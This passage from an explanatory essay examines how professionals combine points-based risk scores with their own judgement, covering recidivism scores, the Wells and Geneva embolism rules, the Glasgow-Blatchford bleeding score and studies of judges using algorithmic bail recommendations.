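Rudin's argument is therefore strongest against secret models. She classes COMPAS as secret and thinks it would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. Her argument is weaker against a complicated model with public inputs and calibrated probabilities, because people can already adjust that model's result, and visible points only make it easier to do this well. Researchers could measure how much easier by asking judges to weigh the same facts with and without the rows in front of them.

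### Likelihood, stakes and desert

Some outside facts should change the decision but not the score, because they don't make the outcome more or less likely. They affect how bad the outcome would be, how much harm the alternatives would do, or what somebody deserves.

| Outside fact | What it affects | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| A patient has stopped taking his tablets | likelihood of a stroke | the score |
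| A patient would bleed dangerously on an anticoagulant | harm from treatment | the cut-off for treating |
| A defendant is the only carer for a small child | harm from detention | the cut-off for detaining |
| A crime was crueller than the charge suggests | what the offender deserves | the sentence |

A fact can belong in more than one row. Cruelty in the current crime should also get points for predicting new arrests if separate evidence shows that it does.

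Likelihood and stakes are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect on a decision. Suppose a parole board thinks that releasing a man who is then arrested is as bad as holding a man who would have stayed out of trouble. It should release anyone with a risk below 50%, which means a total below 1. If a particular man's re-arrest would be twice as bad as usual, the board should release him only if his odds of arrest are below 1 to 2, which means a risk below 33% and a total below 0.31. The higher stakes lower the cut-off by ln 2, or 0.69 points.

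Adding 0.69 points to his total and keeping the old cut-off would lead to the same decision. But if his total was 0 before the addition, his file will show a risk of 42% when the true figure is 27%. A parole officer who reads the file later may take the 42% literally, allow for the possible harm again and supervise him too closely. And when researchers check the scores against arrests, the score will seem to overestimate these men's risk.

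The psychologist Ward Edwards kept probabilities and values apart in his designs for military warning systems. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) divides a decision into 13 tasks. People judge the value of each possible outcome ahead of time. When evidence arrives, they judge only how strongly it favours one explanation over another. Near the end, a computer combines the probabilities and values to find the action with the highest expected value.

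What an offender deserves is harder to fit into this calculation. A judge can accept that a kidnapper's risk is low and still give him a long sentence for what he has already done.

Northpointe's guidance uses the word "override" both for correcting a risk and for changing a decision. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* allows staff to override a recommended level of supervision because of the type of crime, on grounds of policy or professional experience. It also encourages them to override "the computed risk" when the calculation leaves out aggravating or mitigating circumstances. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases and asks them to record why. Those records would be more useful if the form had separate spaces for a corrected risk and a changed decision.

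### Asking people for likelihood ratios

If there are no data on a fact, somebody has to estimate its likelihood ratio. The alternative is to estimate the final probability directly, which people often do badly. *Estimating disease likelihood* discusses a survey in which only slightly more than half of the clinicians came within 20 percentage points of the correct probability for patients with possible angina or stroke. Fewer than one in ten did so for a possible blood clot in a deep vein. Most of those who were wrong guessed too high.

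Edwards proposed that people judge each piece of evidence and a computer combine their judgements using Bayes' rule. When there are several possible explanations, people give a likelihood ratio for each pair of explanations (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968, *Probabilistic information processing systems*). A risk score needs only one ratio for each piece of evidence, because it has just two outcomes.

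Edwards tested this in a long simulation in which people weighed signs that a war might be coming. He found it at least twice as efficient at extracting information as the best of three other systems. The simulation had no correct answers, so this result can't show that people's ratios were accurate. But he also ran a smaller experiment in which he could calculate the right answers. There, estimating likelihood ratios worked far better than estimating the final odds. The results were roughly comparable with the best possible ones, though sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

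His explanation was that people are conservative, meaning they change their minds less than the evidence justifies. The computer avoids this by doing the revising for them.

Edwards also tested whether people should see the current odds while they estimate the next ratio, and the data suggested that they shouldn't. For a risk score, this would mean asking the judge how strong the new fact is before revealing the defendant's total. This fits the apartment experiments, where seeing the weights did no clear harm to people who had already made their own estimates. The judge could still compare the new fact with the list of rows, as long as nobody had filled it in yet.

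The form of the question matters too. *Bayesian clinical reasoning* (2008) describes a study of 50 clinicians on a tropical medicine course. They estimated how often each diagnostic test is positive in people with a disease and negative in people without it, and the researchers calculated likelihood ratios from these estimates. The clinicians also rated each test in one of five categories, from "useless" to "very strong". The researchers compared both sets of answers with an expert system.

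For positive results, the ratios from the clinicians' percentages were typically too low by a factor of about 12, while those from the categories were too low by a factor of only about 1.5. In a score with an m of 1, these errors would equal about 2.5 and 0.4 points. Yet the clinicians overestimated the final probability of disease with both methods, which is another reason to use a table to combine the evidence.

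These results may not carry over to a courtroom. Medical tests have measured likelihood ratios that doctors can learn, and the reference values in this study came from a computer program. Nobody has comparable figures for a letter from a defendant's employer. A range is probably safer than a single number. If a judge thinks L is between 1.5 and 3, a risk of 50% becomes 60% to 75%. When every value in that range leads to the same decision, the exact number of points doesn't matter.

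### Giving the fact its own row

If the same outside fact keeps coming up, such as in staff's written reasons for overrides, the designers should record it for everyone, including people for whom it is absent, and refit the score once the outcomes are known. The written reasons alone aren't enough to work out how many points the fact should get, because staff who agree with a score have no reason to mention the fact.

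New data are usually scarce at first, so refitting the whole model is risky. Nieboer and colleagues studied this problem with a calculator that predicts whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The calculator used three inputs and was built from data on about 3,600 men in Rotterdam. They wanted to add a newer blood test and had results for it from 1,243 men at five other European sites. They extended the calculator with data from one site at a time and tested it on the other four.

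In the table below, a calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme.

| Method | Numbers to estimate | Average AUC | Average calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old calculator, without the new test | 0 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Refit every weight | 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Rescale the old result and add the new test | 3 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Likelihood ratio from two separate models | 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
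| Likelihood ratio from one model | 6 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pool old and new data, filling in missing tests | 5 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The new test improved the ranking by about the same amount with every method. Calibration varied much more, and the method that estimated the fewest numbers did best. But its calibration slopes ranged from 0.55 to 1.72 across sites, so a hospital that used it could still have had poorly calibrated predictions.

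This method suits a points score well because the designers can keep all the existing points and estimate only a new starting value, a new multiplier and the points for the extra row. If they still have the original data, Nieboer and colleagues recommend pooling them with the new data, which performed consistently well in their simulations. They also warn that multiplying by a likelihood ratio doesn't correct errors in the old weights. A judge's adjustment doesn't correct them either, so if the original total overstates the risk, the answer will still be too high even when the judge adds the right number of points.

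Some researchers change even less. *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score* describes how a Swiss hospital added a blood measurement to two models for patients with COVID-19. The researchers kept the existing weights fixed and estimated only the weight for the new measurement.

Assuming no overlap, refitting the recidivism score would give the invented fact 0.98 points, which rounds to 1, and lower the starting value by 0.29. A fact with a likelihood ratio close to 1 isn't worth adding as a row. *Incorporating Known Genetic Variants Does Not Improve the Accuracy of PSA Testing* applied this criterion to genetic variants that might improve a common blood test for prostate cancer, and found that they did not.

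In principle, a hospital could add a new fact to a black-box model as well as to a simple one, because the best-calibrated method in the prostate study needs only the old model's prediction for each patient. However, the review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* found several ways to update regression models but none for more complicated ones such as deep neural networks.

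## Scores that include the user's own judgement as an item

A risk score can't list every fact that might matter, but it can include the user's own judgement as an item. The Wells score does this for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Doctors add 3 points if they think every other diagnosis is less likely than an embolism, and they can base that opinion on anything they know about the patient.

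Fewer than one in ten patients whom doctors evaluate for a pulmonary embolism have one, according to the current American guideline (Creager and colleagues, 2026). Wells (2001) explains in *Excluding PE at the bedside without diagnostic imaging* that the symptoms have many other causes and that the lung scans of the time often gave no clear answer. Philip Wells and colleagues had published the Wells score in 2000, after choosing seven items from a list of 40. Gibson, Sohne and colleagues (2008) later recalculated the odds ratios in 3,306 patients at 12 Dutch hospitals, in *Further validation and simplification of the Wells clinical decision rule*.

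| Item | Points | Points doubled | Odds ratio, original data | Odds ratio, Dutch data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a leg vein | 3 | 6 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Other diagnoses are less likely than embolism | 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Immobilisation or surgery in the past four weeks | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Earlier clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
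| Coughing up blood | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

A total above 4 classes an embolism as "likely", and the patient goes straight to a CT scan. Other patients first have a D-dimer test for fragments of dissolved clot in the blood, and if the result is normal, they don't need a scan. Doubling the points makes them all whole numbers and moves the threshold to more than 8 out of 25, without changing any decision.

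### How far the 3 points go

The doctor's opinion can't make an embolism "likely" by itself, because 3 points is below the threshold, but adding any one of the 1.5-point items brings the total to 4.5, which is above it. Without the opinion, a patient with no signs of a clot in the leg would need all three 1.5-point items, or two of them plus both 1-point items. The opinion decides the category in 25 of the 64 possible combinations of the other six items.

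Suppose a woman of 58 has sudden chest pain and a heart rate of 105, but none of the other five items. A doctor who thinks an embolism is the most likely cause gives her 4.5 points and sends her for a scan, while one who suspects pneumonia gives her 1.5 points and orders the blood test.

The opinion also affects totals more than the leg signs do, although each is worth 3 points. In the Dutch study, doctors gave the 3 points for their opinion to 62% of patients, but only 6% had signs of a clot in the leg. If the items were uncorrelated, the opinion would account for more than half of the variation in totals and the leg signs for about an eighth, according to the formula that Paruolo and colleagues used for league tables.

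### What the opinion adds

Testuz, Le Gal and colleagues (2006), in *Influence of specific alternative diagnoses on the probability of pulmonary embolism*, studied 913 emergency patients at three Swiss and French hospitals. Before the diagnostic tests, doctors wrote down the most likely alternative diagnosis and whether it was at least as likely as an embolism. They based these judgements partly on chest X-rays, which are not a separate item in the Wells score.

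When doctors thought an embolism was the most likely diagnosis, 48% of patients had one, compared with 12% of other patients. Doctors held this opinion about 66% of the patients who had an embolism and 22% of those who didn't, so its likelihood ratio was 2.9. The opposite opinion had a likelihood ratio of 0.44. Doctors answer the question for every patient, so the score also takes into account the absence of suspicion, which doctors can easily forget when they adjust a total by hand.

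Reserving the points in advance also helps with double counting. In Wells's original data, the opinion had an odds ratio of 6.2 by itself but 4.6 once the regression included the other items. Some of its apparent strength therefore came from facts that the score already counted separately, and the regression removed that overlap.

The overlap is fairly small. *The physician's estimation 'alternative diagnosis is less likely than pulmonary embolism'* (Klok, Zidane and colleagues, 2008) compared doctors' opinions with the rest of the score in the Dutch data. With each extra point from the other items, the odds that a doctor would award the 3 points rose by a factor of 1.2. However, the regression can correct only for the average overlap, so if a doctor forms an opinion mainly from heart rate, the score will still largely count that patient's heart rate twice.

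A fixed number of points also hides differences between opinions. Testuz and colleagues found that the risk of an embolism depended on which alternative the doctor had in mind:

| Alternative at least as likely as embolism | Patients | Had an embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric condition, mostly anxiety | 55 | 2% |
| Chest wall pain | 149 | 7% |
| Pneumonia | 67 | 27% |
| Cancer | 22 | 36% |

The Wells score gives all these patients 0 points for the item. A designer could use different points for anxiety and pneumonia, but some of the groups are too small to set those points reliably. Testuz and colleagues also warn against sending the anxious patients home without tests. One of their reasons is a "black box" effect, meaning that nobody knows what made the doctors suspect anxiety, even though everyone can see how many points the opinion is worth.

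### How well doctors agree

The review *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* calls the item asking whether an embolism is the most likely diagnosis a notable limitation, because it is subjective and has a large weight. In *Pulmonary embolism risk assessment screening tools*, Nordenholz, Naviaux and colleagues tested how well doctors agreed on it at an American emergency department. A senior doctor and a trainee assessed the same patients without seeing each other's answers. Their kappa was only 0.50 for this item, compared with 0.94 for a fast heart rate.

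But they agreed no better on some items that sound more objective. The kappa was 0.54 for signs of a clot in the leg and 0.41 for immobilisation. Removing the judgement item would therefore leave a lot of disagreement in the score.

Some disagreement comes from the wording. According to Klok and colleagues, a doctor who thinks another diagnosis is exactly as likely as an embolism should add 0 points. MDCalc words the item as "PE #1 diagnosis or equally likely", so the same doctor would add 3. If two doctors think the woman with a heart rate of 105 is equally likely to have an embolism or pneumonia, one could give her 1.5 points and the other 4.5.

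Doctors may also use the item differently from one hospital to another. The Dutch doctors thought an embolism was the most likely diagnosis in 62% of patients, and the Swiss and French doctors in only 33%, although embolisms were slightly more common among their patients (24% versus 20%). The patients may have differed in other ways. But the Dutch doctors' answers helped decide who went straight to a scan, so a doctor who already wanted a scan had a reason to award the 3 points. The Swiss and French doctors were answering a separate question that added no points.

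### The revised Geneva score

The designers of the revised Geneva score wanted to avoid this problem. *Prediction of pulmonary embolism in the emergency department* (2006) gives their aim as a simple score "independent from physicians' implicit judgment". It has these items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Heart rate of 95 or more | 5 |
| Heart rate of 75 to 94 | 3 |
| Pain when a doctor presses on the leg's deep veins, with swelling in one leg | 4 |
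| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Earlier clot in a leg or lung | 3 |
| Recent surgery under general anaesthetic, or a broken leg | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Older than 65 | 1 |

A total of 0 to 3 is low, 4 to 10 is intermediate and 11 or more is high. The woman with a heart rate of 105 gets 5 points from either doctor, so both would order the blood test first.

It is harder to tell whether leaving out the opinion makes predictions better or worse. The meta-analysis *Clinical decision rules for excluding pulmonary embolism* (2011) combined results from 52 studies:

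| Method | Studies | Patients with an embolism it flagged | Patients without one it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's opinion, no score | 15 | 85% | 51% |
| Wells, flagging totals of 2 or more | 19 | 84% | 58% |
| Wells, flagging totals above 4 | 11 | 60% | 80% |
| Revised Geneva | 4 | 91% | 37% |

The revised Geneva score missed the fewest embolisms but also cleared the fewest patients. This may only reflect its cut-off, since raising the Wells cut-off changes both figures by even more. The studies also covered different patients. Doctors without a score did almost as well as the Wells score with its lower cut-off, which suggests that their judgement contains a lot of useful information. The meta-analysis still recommends standard rules because unaided doctors cleared fewer patients who had no embolism.

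Douma, Mos and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of 4 clinical decision rules in the diagnostic management*, made a fairer comparison by applying four rules to the same patients: the Wells score, the revised Geneva score, and a version of each with simpler points. All four were similarly good at ruling out an embolism when the D-dimer test was normal. The Hospitalist adds that the rules disagreed on 30% of patients, but CT scans found no embolisms among those with a normal D-dimer test.

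This is good evidence that any of the four rules is safe when doctors combine it with the blood test. It is weaker evidence about the opinion item because, as Gibson and colleagues point out, the low number of missed clots is mainly due to the blood test.

*Which Is More Valuable in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Thromboembolism?* found a higher AUC for the Wells score than for a modified Geneva score, and suggests that this may be because the Wells score includes the opinion of experienced doctors. But the two scores also differ in their other items. Comparing the Wells score with and without the opinion item, in the same patients, would be a better test.

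### One point per item

The number of points given to the user's judgement seems to matter little. Gibson and colleagues gave every Wells item 1 point and called an embolism "likely" at 2 points or more. The AUC was 0.736, compared with 0.744 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance. Among patients with an "unlikely" score and a normal blood test, 0.5% had a clot within three months under either version.

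In the one-point version, the doctor's opinion decides the category only for patients with exactly one other item. A patient with cancer who is coughing up blood is rated "likely" whatever the doctor thinks. In the original score, the same patient has 2 points without the doctor's opinion and 5 with it, so the opinion decides the category.

### Current guidance

British guidance still uses the original points. NICE's *Suspected DVT* lists all seven Wells items and sets the threshold at more than 4. The American guideline allows doctors to use the Wells score, the revised Geneva score or their overall impression.

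It also says that a newer rule, YEARS, can be useful. YEARS keeps only three of the Wells items: signs of a clot in the leg, coughing up blood, and embolism as the most likely diagnosis. If none applies, a patient with a D-dimer level below 1,000 micrograms per litre can avoid a scan. If any applies, the limit falls to 500. For a patient with a level of 700 and neither of the first two items, the doctor's opinion determines whether they are scanned. Creager and colleagues cite a European trial in which YEARS, combined with a blood-test limit that rises with age, missed few clots and was more efficient than the age-based limit alone.

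NICE also uses a Wells score for clots in the leg, where the doctor's opinion can lower the score instead of raising it. Nine findings, such as a swollen calf, add 1 point each, and the doctor subtracts 2 points if another diagnosis is at least as likely. A total of 2 or more means a clot is likely. Someone with three findings therefore goes from "likely" to "unlikely" if the doctor thinks a torn muscle is equally likely.

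If a doctor skips the question, the effect depends on whether the item adds or subtracts points. In the lung score, a blank counts the same as judging another diagnosis at least as likely, so it could delay a necessary scan. In the leg score, a blank leaves the total higher than that judgement would, so it could lead to an unnecessary scan.

The item is also hard to automate. *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria* (Zhang, Rameau and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that calculated Wells scores from the records of 202 emergency visits at two New York hospitals. The program searched nurses' notes for phrases such as "coughing up blood", but it didn't look for the doctor's opinion. The researchers gave every patient the item's 3 points, assuming that the doctors were very concerned because they had all ordered CT scans for a suspected embolism.

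Giving every patient the 3 points for the doctor's judgement turned that item into a constant, so in effect the score used the other six items and a threshold of more than 1. The program's categories matched those from a manual review in 92% of cases, but the reviewers had also given everyone the 3 points, so the agreement doesn't show that software can replace the doctor's answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting software fill in the items it can find accurately and asking doctors for the rest.

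### The same points for every doctor

A fixed weight limits how much damage a confident mistake can do. Doctors add 3 points whether they are certain of an embolism or only narrowly favour it. In the Dutch data, the item multiplied the odds by 3.6, enough to raise a risk of 20% to 47%. A doctor who is sure that the pain comes from a broken rib can withhold those 3 points but can't subtract any from the other items. If the patient has signs of a clot in the leg and had surgery last week, the total is at least 4.5, which is still high enough for a scan.

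The limit is a disadvantage when the doctor has very strong evidence. Suppose another hospital scanned the patient an hour ago and found no clot. Withholding 3 points is far too small an adjustment for that evidence, so the doctor would have to ignore the score.

With a single weight, a beginner's judgement also counts as much as an expert's. As an invented example, suppose a patient's risk of embolism is 20% when the doctor thinks another diagnosis is at least as likely. If a specialist's opinion that embolism is more likely multiplies the odds by 6, the risk should rise to 60%, but if a new trainee's opinion multiplies them by only 2, it should rise to 33%. A weight based on both doctors' patients might give 47% for each, too low for the specialist's patient and too high for the trainee's. Testuz and colleagues note that unaided assessments may be less accurate when the doctor has less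 experience.

Because the form records the doctor's opinion separately from the other items, a hospital can check how well that opinion predicts an embolism. It could count how often each doctor awards the 3 points and how many of those patients have an embolism. If one doctor awards them to 80% of patients and another to 30% of similar patients, the hospital can ask why. With enough records, it could estimate separate points for trainees and specialists, though few doctors would see enough embolisms to get reliable points of their own.

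## Whether professionals' adjustments improve on the score

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of a fact that should override a formula's prediction. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who then learns that he has just broken his leg should drop the prediction, even though the formula has no item for broken legs.

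Lowering a probability from 90% to 1% takes 6.8 points on the recidivism score's scale, more than that score's whole range. Nobody needs to work out the exact points for a fact that changes the probability this much.

Yet Meehl is better known for defending formulas. In 1954 he reviewed studies that compared formulas with trained experts and found that the formulas usually predicted at least as well. When William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did clearly better in only a few. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) quotes Meehl's later remark that no other controversy in social science had produced so many varied studies pointing so uniformly in one direction.

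Most of that research compared experts with formulas and didn't test whether experts could improve a formula's answer by correcting it. In principle, an expert could accept the formula's answer in ordinary cases and depart from it only in "broken leg" cases, where a rare but decisive fact is missing from the formula. The usual explanation for why this goes wrong is that people think they have found such a fact too often.

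Suppose a formula is right in 792 of 1,000 cases, and 10 of its mistakes are true broken-leg cases. Someone who overrides it only in those 10 gets 802 right. Suppose the same person also overrides it in 100 other cases, chosen no better than at random. The formula would have been right in about 80 of these and wrong in about 20, so overriding it causes a net loss of about 60 correct answers. The person ends up with about 742 right, fewer than the formula alone.

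### Information, noise or both

An expert's judgement can therefore contain useful information and still make predictions worse. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with a simple model:

outcome = X + U + chance

expert's prediction = sign of X + sign of U + the expert's own inconsistency

X stands for the recorded facts and U for something only the expert can observe. The expert notices whether X and U are each above or below average (+1 or −1), but not by how much. A formula that uses the exact value of X can be far more accurate than this expert without using U. But the expert's prediction still contains information about U that no formula based on X could supply.

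Comparing accuracy alone can't distinguish this expert from one who has no information about U and judges X poorly. Alur and his co-authors designed a test that can, and applied it to a points score that hospitals use for internal bleeding.

### The Glasgow-Blatchford Score

The Glasgow-Blatchford Score helps emergency doctors decide which patients with bleeding in the digestive tract need to stay in hospital. It estimates the risk that a patient will need a blood transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or will die within 30 days. It has nine inputs:

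- two blood tests, for urea and haemoglobin
- systolic blood pressure and pulse
- heart failure and liver disease
- black stools, which contain digested blood
- fainting
- sex, which has no points of its own but changes the points for haemoglobin

Totals run from 0 to 23, and American and international guidelines say that patients with 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score has no item for anticoagulants, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a doctor can ask whether the patient takes them.

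Alur and colleagues used the records of 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, which they defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

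| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes among those it admitted, as a share of all bad outcomes | Patients without a bad outcome whom it sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit above 0 points | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit above 1 point | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit above 2 points | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit above 7 points | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

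The cut-off of 7 produces the most correct decisions, but no hospital would want it, because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who go on to have a bad outcome. The cut-off of 1 is a more realistic alternative to the doctors' judgment. Among 1,000 patients, it would miss about 8 bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 4, and admit about 390 patients unnecessarily, compared with their 440. The score is only arguably more accurate, because on these rounded figures, whether the doctors' decisions are better depends on whether missing one bad outcome is worse than about 13 unnecessary admissions.

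#### Swapping the doctors' decisions

To find out whether the doctors used anything beyond the nine inputs, the researchers took these steps:

1. They paired patients who had the same values for all nine inputs.
2. For each pair, they tossed a coin (in software) to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients.
3. They counted how many decisions were now wrong.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times and checked how often the shuffled decisions did as well as the real ones.

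If doctors had no useful extra information, they would be choosing at random which of two identical-looking patients to admit, and swapping the two would do no harm on average.

Among 1,000 exactly matched pairs, a swap would have added mistakes in 42 and removed them in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had been admitted or both had the same outcome. If the doctors had been guessing, a result this lopsided would happen less than once in ten billion tries. When the researchers paired almost everyone, swaps would have added mistakes in 66 pairs and removed them in 4, although 265 of those 1,808 pairs didn't match exactly.

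So the doctors almost certainly used something that the score leaves out, or their decisions affected the outcomes. But the benefit was small. The doctors made about 40 more correct decisions for the 2,000 patients than coin-tossing within the 1,000 pairs would have, a gain of 2 percentage points. They might have shown more skill if they had sent more patients home, since they could only distinguish between two patients by treating them differently.

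These results fit together if doctors know something extra but are also very cautious. Their extra information helps them choose between two patients with the same inputs, while their caution leads them to admit many low-risk patients who would go home under the score. Using the nine inputs inconsistently could also make doctors less accurate, despite their extra information.

The test's main weakness is that doctors' decisions may have affected the outcomes, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't allow for this. Suppose two identical patients would both have recovered without treatment, but only one is admitted to a ward. That patient might have a procedure simply because a specialist is nearby, and the procedure would then count as evidence of the emergency doctor's foresight. At these hospitals, a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers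 counted returns to hospital among patients who had gone home. These two facts reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

The doctors were also making ordinary admission decisions, not recording corrections to a total. The study shows that they had information worth adding to the score, but not that they would have added it well.

#### Combining the score with the doctor

Alur and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to use the doctors' information without their excess caution. They split the patients into seven groups of similar risk. Within each group, no decision tree with up to three levels of questions could do much to separate the patients who would have a bad outcome from the others, even using the Glasgow-Blatchford total. They then let the doctor's decision change the prediction by a different amount in each group. The Wells score gives the doctor's opinion the same points for every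 patient, but this method can ignore the opinion in groups where it adds nothing.

They also proved how much this can help. Leaving aside a small allowance for imperfect grouping, the average squared error within a group falls by at least

4 × (share both admitted and with a bad outcome − share admitted × share with a bad outcome)²

compared with any of the small trees. The squared error is the square of the gap between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0.

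For example, suppose 50 of the 100 patients in a group have a bad outcome. The doctors admit 60, of whom 40 have a bad outcome. The expression in brackets is 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.10, so the error must fall by at least 0.04. Predicting 50% for everyone gives an error of 0.250. Predicting 67% for the admitted patients and 25% for the others gives 0.208, a fall of 0.042.

With real patients the benefit was smaller. The researchers set up the method with 2,893 patients and tested it on the other 724. Adding the doctors' decisions reduced the squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

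The groups may be more useful for deciding when to consult a doctor. For each of the seven groups, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, possible policies. One policy automatically admits the highest-risk group, about 7.6% of patients, and leaves the rest to doctors. The doctors had admitted everyone in that group, so this policy would not have changed any of their decisions, but it would protect future patients in the group from a doctor's oversight.

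Another policy consults doctors about only one group and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of patients with a bad outcome and 53.6% of those without one, while doctors admitted 77.0% of those without one. But 97.4% is below the 99% minimum in guidelines for automatic rules. The gain over the score alone is modest, since admitting everyone above 2 points caught 97% of bad outcomes and admitted 57% of patients without one in the full data. The researchers also chose this policy by its results on the test patients, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

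### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The bleeding studies compared doctors' judgments with a score's predictions, but didn't test how seeing a score affected those judgments. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared a judge's decisions made with and without a risk score. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), it was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

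The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial. It uses a person's age, charges and criminal history, but not race or sex. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and flags a high risk of violent crime. Another formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, this was either release on a signature or cash bail, which the person must pay to get out.

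A point may not represent the same amount of evidence for every factor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, that the designers appear to have rounded odds ratios instead of their logarithms. A factor with an odds ratio of 8 adds three times as much to the log-odds as one with an odds ratio of 2, but this rounding would give it four times the points.

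For two and a half years, half of the eligible defendants had a printed score at their first hearing, according to a county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases:

| Judge's decision | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
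|---|---|---|
| Signature, as recommended | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature, against the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, against the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases, so the judge still departed from the recommendation about a quarter of the time.

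#### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

It is hard to tell whether those decisions were better. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released on a signature. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects almost every study of judges.

Randomisation solves this problem for one important comparison. The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misbehaves, and setting bail for someone who would have behaved. The number of people who would have behaved is about the same in both halves of a randomised trial. So if the judge releases 5 fewer well-behaved people in one half, the judge must have made about 5 more unnecessary bail decisions there, although nobody can tell which ones they were.

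Suppose without the score, a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, and 140 of them misbehave. With the score, the judge releases 680 of another 1,000, and 125 misbehave. The judge makes 15 fewer mistaken releases. But the number of well-behaved people released falls from 560 to 555, so the judge also makes 5 more unnecessary bail decisions. Altogether, the score has prevented 10 mistakes.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. Their analysis used about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present the results as an illustration of the method. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* by Griffin, Danser and colleagues, is dated January 2024.

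#### Would the score have done better alone?

No defendants had their bail decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for the score's error rate. Even so, they found that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, whether or not the judge saw the score. For missed court dates, the judge was the better choice if one unnecessary bail decision was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed appearance. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The data did not clearly favour the score alone under any weights the researchers tried.

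Much of the apparent benefit of the judge's adjustments may come from the formula's lower cut-off. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge set it in about 25%. Raising the formula's cut-off would also have led to fewer unnecessary bail decisions. To find out whether the judge had better information, researchers would have to compare the judge with a score that released the same number of people.

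Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the trial included only one judge, who saw the score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time, or might apply what they learn from the scored cases to the others. Either would make the score's effect look smaller than if the judge saw it every time. Results from one judge also can't show how others would respond.

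### Sentencing in Virginia

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. Their study covered many courts but had no random assignment, so other changes at the time could have affected the results. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) summarise the findings in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were often lenient with young defendants who had high scores. Judges also used the scores less over time. The policy didn't bring the improvement in public safety that its designers had expected.

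The leniency towards young people is hard to call right or wrong. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may accept the score's estimate of risk but think the offender less blameworthy, so a later arrest wouldn't show that the judge misjudged the risk.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

Bail is a better setting for testing predictions because the law gives judges a narrower task. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there were supposed to release most people while limiting misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). They weren't allowed to consider guilt or punishment.

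The algorithm added up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, giving one total from 0 to 73 for missing court and another from 0 to 30 for a new arrest. Judges saw each total only as a score from 1 to 6, along with a recommendation. They had training in the scoring system and could work out the full totals. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, all of whom had the highest score for a new arrest.

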